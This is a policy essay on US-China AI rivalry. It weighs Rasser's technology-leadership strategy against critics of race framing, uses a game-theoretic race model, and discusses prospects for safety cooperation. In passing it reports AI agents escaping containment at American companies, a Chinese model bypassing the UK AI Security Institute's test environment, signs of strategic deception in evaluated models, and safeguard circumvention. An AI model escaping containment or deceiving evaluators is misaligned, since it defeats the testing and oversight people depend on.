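Rasser said the United States' goal was to remain the world's leading technology power, so that it could empower its citizens, compete economically and protect its interests without compromising its values or sovereignty. He said this would take decades. He credited President Biden and Congress with useful first steps on supply chains, research funding and alliances, but thought there was still no national technology strategy to connect those steps.

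Rasser called for three changes in thinking. The first was to stop talking about a new Cold War. The old one was largely military and ideological, whereas the United States and China are economic powers that depend on each other and compete mainly over technology and trade. He still drew on the Cold War comparison in the same essay, citing the space race as a model of successful government planning.

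The second change was to treat economic and national security as "effectively one and the same". Rasser wanted a stronger Commerce Department, a national privacy law, and updates to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. This would give officials better tools. But if every economic question is a security question, the two governments will find it harder to identify subjects on which they can cooperate without suspicion. Rasser does not discuss this drawback in the essay.

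Rasser wanted the government to abandon its hands-off approach to technology. As examples of that approach, he cited the "dearth of regulations on AI and surveillance technologies" and the government's habit of leaving research funding to industry. This suggests he would not simply sacrifice rules for speed, but his stated reason was that the hands-off approach could not secure American competitiveness. He did not say which AI rules he wanted or how they would help companies compete.

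RAND, the policy research organization, has since made an argument that could fill this gap. It describes national competition in AI as five races, one of which is to manage large-scale risk. Accidents, misuse and disruption reduce what a country gains from AI, so a country that handles them badly could have excellent models and still do poorly.

The essay ends with the claim that winning "isn't just about China". The larger victory would be a national renewal that brought prosperity, security and social progress. This softens the framing of AI development as a race that one country wins and the other loses, since Americans could have better schools and laboratories without China having worse ones. But only one country can be the premier technology power, so the rivalry remains.

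Rasser's long timeline also gives countries a reason to put safety ahead of speed. In a competition that lasts for decades, a country can tolerate being a few months late with one model, but not a disaster that turns the public against AI. That reason weakens if people believe one breakthrough will decide the competition, as some now expect of AI systems that improve themselves. Rasser did not consider that possibility in 2021.

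### Leadership as a condition for good governance

The case for putting leadership first is stronger than it appears in the short passages in Rasser's work. A government has far more control over domestic developers than over foreign ones. It can inspect domestic laboratories, require tests and punish violations. A leading country can also learn about dangerous capabilities early, while a country two years behind may find out only when someone uses them against it. If other countries want the leader's chips and models, it can attach safety conditions to the sale.

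The character of the leading country matters too. In a June 2024 report, CNAS judged that AI catastrophes were disproportionately likely to originate in China because of the Communist Party's push to accelerate AI, its record of mishandling crises and its censorship of information about accidents. Events in summer 2026 support part of this comparison. Four American companies told the public that their agents had escaped, which gave others a chance to learn from the incidents.

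Those disclosures also show the limits of the argument, because some of the world's leading AI companies lost containment of their agents. An American lead would not prevent a Chinese accident either, and might make one more likely if Chinese developers hurried to catch up. The 2024 CNAS report itself lists corporate and geopolitical competition among the sources of catastrophic risk.

The main gap in the case is that a country can be well ahead of its rival even when its leading companies are close to one another. Suppose the best American developer is six months ahead of China and one month ahead of its nearest American competitor. If it pauses for three months of extra testing and nobody else does, it will still be three months ahead of China but two months behind the other American company, so it has a strong reason not to use the time that the national lead provides. Thorbecke (2026),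 in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that AI companies often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, although the strongest pressure seems to come from one another.

Leading in AI makes it easier for a government to set norms, but the government may also choose not to set them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, parts of which CNAS reprinted in July 2025, has much the same premise as Rasser's work: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". But according to Breaking Defense's *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* (2025), the plan largely sidestepped norms for military AI, which the previous administration had worked on intently.

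Rasser's complaint about the lack of regulation points to a partial solution. If Washington required the same three months of testing from every American developer, none of them would fall behind another by complying. They would all lose ground to China, but a larger national lead would let the country require more testing without falling behind. Rasser asked for both the lead and more regulation, but he planned how to build the lead in detail, including budgets and visa categories, and left the regulation almost entirely unspecified.

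## The objection that talk of a race undermines AI safety cooperation

Pascal and Hwang (2019) called the description of AI as an arms race "both wrong and counterproductive" in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, which Foreign Policy published on December 11, 2019, thirteen days before Rasser's essay. They thought the description was wrong because AI is a bundle of methods that do everything from recognizing objects to composing symphonies, so it is unclear what winning would mean. It was also counterproductive, they argued, because a country that sees a race will hesitate to share data and software, even for work on climate change or pandemics.

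Pascal and Hwang's expectation that AI would improve military equipment only incrementally for the foreseeable future also now looks dated. China's state security minister warned in September 2026 that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to the country's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

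They proposed that the United States stay ahead in military and intelligence uses of AI while holding official talks with China and Russia on AI safety, military AI and AI in nuclear command. American and Chinese researchers and companies would work together on civilian applications. The idea of official talks came from the National Security Commission on AI, one of the bodies whose race language they criticized.

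Pascal and Hwang's position is closer to Rasser's than their title suggests. They called American leadership in AI "imperative" and, like Rasser, wanted the United States to shape the rules for its use. They differed mainly on China's role. Pascal and Hwang wanted China in the safety talks, while Rasser and his coauthors named only allies and partners for joint research on safety. However, the reason that CNAS (2019) gave for working with foreign researchers, "great benefit and little detriment" to the United States, does not obviously apply only to allies.

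No prominent critic of race talk seems to have answered Rasser by name. Pascal and Hwang were responding to the commission and Andrew Yang, then a presidential candidate. Later critics address politicians, companies or race framing in general. Their objection is harder to apply to Rasser, since he rejected "Cold War" language and warned about shortcuts on safety. But his strategy requires the United States to stay ahead of China, and if pursuing a lead itself harms safety cooperation, milder language will not prevent the harm.

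### How a race lowers safety

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual race from those of the race narrative. A developer that fears losing has a reason to spend less time on testing, even if its rival is far behind. Fear also makes agreements harder, because a government that believes its rival will do anything to win expects it to cheat, and politicians who propose talks look naive or worse. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

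*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between safety and speed mathematically. Each developer has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* = 0, a developer does not care who wins, and when *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

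Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, its rival could win by choosing a level just under 0.5, which would be worth about 0.5 to the rival. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5), so the rival would race. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.6, where the rival gains nothing by racing. The rival would then have to go below 0.3 to win, and letting the leader win would also be worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). The result is a 40 percent chance of disaster, although both developers would have preferred a safe AI.

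In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the model, halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, which supports both Rasser and his critics. But their approaches could conflict. If measures that double a country's lead also double its rival's enmity, safety does not change. Export controls could plausibly have both effects.

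The average chance of disaster also depends on the number of developers. With capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity at its maximum, it is 67 percent for two developers and 83 percent for five. Less intuitively, the chance for two developers falls to 50 percent if neither knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. This is a reason to be cautious about sharing details of what each side's models can do, but it has little bearing on sharing reports of accidents.

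These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. In the model, the race has a single finish line and only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, many developers have powerful systems in use at once, so an accident at the fifth-place company could be just as serious.

### Companies and the race story

More recent critics add that companies have promoted the race story because it helps them resist regulation. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples going back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The site warned that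 the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, grants for the sake of argument that the rivalry matters and asks whether removing rules would help win it. For that to work, extra speed would have to produce a lasting lead, rules would have to slow developers substantially, and the speed would have to add more to national security than the loss of oversight took away. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The first assumption looks weakest, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri's case against the second is less secure, because much of the research on how regulation affects innovation comes from environmental policy.

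This criticism damages the companies more than Rasser, who complained that America had too few AI rules. A self-serving claim can also be true, and Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race story have legitimate concerns. The companies also disagree about which policies the race calls for. Anthropic has cited China when asking for tighter export controls, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

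The article names SCSP, where Rasser now works, among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. It also names RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and discloses that the foundation that funded both is also Transformer's main funder.

### The case for competing anyway

The United States and China would be rivals in AI even if Americans didn't call it a race. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Each government now treats the other's technology as a security problem. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, mentions American restrictions on advanced Chinese humanoid robots and a claim in a Chinese government database that Anthropic's Claude contained a backdoor. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after that claim.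 A change of vocabulary would not remove the reasons officials on both sides had for these measures.

A secure lead could also buy time for safety, as the model suggests.

Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, a CNAS report of April 2025, went further and argued that talking about risk can help Beijing. Many developing countries want AI for economic growth and suspect that strict safety rules would hold them back. When American officials dwell on threats to human survival, China can win those countries over with a more hopeful message. They may then adopt Chinese AI, and Drexel thought China's deficient safety culture was probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk. Spreading American AI might prevent more harm than a limited agreement with Beijing. Drexel also feared that being nearly equal with an uncooperative China would cause a race to the bottom, so Drexel wanted the United States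 to extend its lead as far as possible.

Part of this objection concerns what American officials emphasize in public, so it doesn't count against negotiating in private. Drexel recommended that the United States quietly expand its safety diplomacy. The bigger difficulty is that Chinese models have since come close to American ones. If near-equality is as dangerous as Drexel thought, some of the danger is already here, and a plan to build a wider lead does little about it in the meantime.

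Governments can also compete and negotiate at the same time. *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025) called for tighter controls on AI chips alongside the regular talks with China that CNAS recommended that March. Drexel was one of the paper's eight contributors.

*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, explains how the two countries could discuss AI safety without helping a rival. They would discuss how to organize safety tests and how to build filters around a finished model. They would not share the specific tricks that make a model misbehave or anything about its inner workings. American scientists set a precedent during the Cold War when they told the Soviet Union about technology for preventing the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

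### Whether the framing causes racing

The events of 2026 suggest that race framing does not make cooperation impossible. The two governments had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and no others in the next two years. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that after another summit the United States had announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. That same month, Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America would keep leading China.

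Chinese officials also mixed rivalry with talk of safety, in two statements that don't commit China to anything. In a July speech in Shanghai, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". Thorbecke notes that Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", apparently a complaint about American restrictions. In September Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid an arms race, The Straits Times reported.

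So rivals who see AI as a race can still hold safety talks, as the CNAS advice assumes. But the race framing may have delayed or weakened these talks, as critics argue. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, argues that cooperation on safety becomes "politically difficult" if governments see every advance in AI as one side's loss. Nobody can observe how the two years after Geneva would have gone without race talk, and the direct evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal. In one example from Transformer, a participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails to argue their case.

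Critics also argue that China is not running the race that Americans describe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction", promoted almost entirely in the West. China's AI Plus initiative does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), its latest five-year plan mentions AGI only cautiously, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power for a national project. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and warn that an American sprint could change that.

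This is reasonable evidence about Beijing's stated priorities but weaker evidence about what China would do with more chips, since a country that lacks the means to race behaves much like one that does not want to. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, and a secret state program would not appear in a published plan.

American policy may undermine cooperation more than talk of a race does. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* attributes the failure in Geneva to a mismatch in which the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. Before the 2026 talks, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety discussions could become another attempt to contain the country. Thorbecke thinks officials fear this because Washington has already used "national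 security" to justify blacklists and export controls. This is a problem for Rasser because he gave up the language of the Cold War but supported the 2022 chip controls, which seem to be what Beijing objects to.

### Whether a lead goes to safety

The model assumes that a leader turns its whole lead into safety, because the lead has no other use in the model. A real government or company could instead use its lead to get further ahead, make money or build weapons.

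The American record in 2026 is mixed. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, which covered evaluations of frontier models. The wish to stay ahead therefore did not rule out safety measures. Anthropic said the same month that slowing development "would likely be a good thing", and in September OpenAI's chief scientist called for "voluntary slowdowns" until the industry had shared safety standards. Trump dismissed the more alarming warnings and presented the lead over China as something to protect.

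The campaign against SB 1047 is probably more telling, because opponents argued that mandatory testing would let China get ahead even though the American lead in models was wider in 2024 than it is now. This was one state bill, and a president who felt secure might behave differently. But the campaign suggests that some companies will say the lead is too small to give up any of it for safety, however large it is.

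### Whether China would keep an agreement

Chinese regulators have been writing about loss of control over AI for two years. In a September 2024 safety framework, they said they could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in AI's intelligence. Guidelines from May 2026 require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing has since released a framework warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

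Chinese researchers are working on the same risks. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in July 2025, found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and saw signs that several would engage in strategic deception. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026.

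Company practice is worse. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any model they released over the past year, according to Concordia. In US government tests, DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers 94 percent of the time when testers used standard methods of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the closed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

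A government can be concerned about AI risk and still be unwilling to slow down. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (CNA, 2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Beijing has called some American warnings "fearmongering", as Thorbecke notes, and regards calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

None of this shows whether China would keep a promise that put it at a disadvantage. The nearest precedent in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* is gene editing. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had secretly edited the genes of newborn twins, Beijing punished him, outlawed unauthorized editing of genes that pass to offspring, and brought many of its rules into line with Western ones, at least on paper. But China was changing its own law after a scandal, not giving up an advantage to a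 rival under a treaty.

An agreement to limit AI development would also be hard to check because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI the way inspectors count planes or missiles. The September incident channel needs less trust, because each government sometimes has its own reasons to use it. If a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally broke into an American hospital network, Beijing would want Washington to know quickly that it was not an attack. If the agent escaped but harmed nobody abroad, Beijing might prefer to say nothing, as might Washington if the agent were American.

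The channel also depends on what governments know, because a government cannot warn its rival about an accident that its own companies have not reported. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and specialists understand the most advanced systems while officials have the power to manage a crisis.
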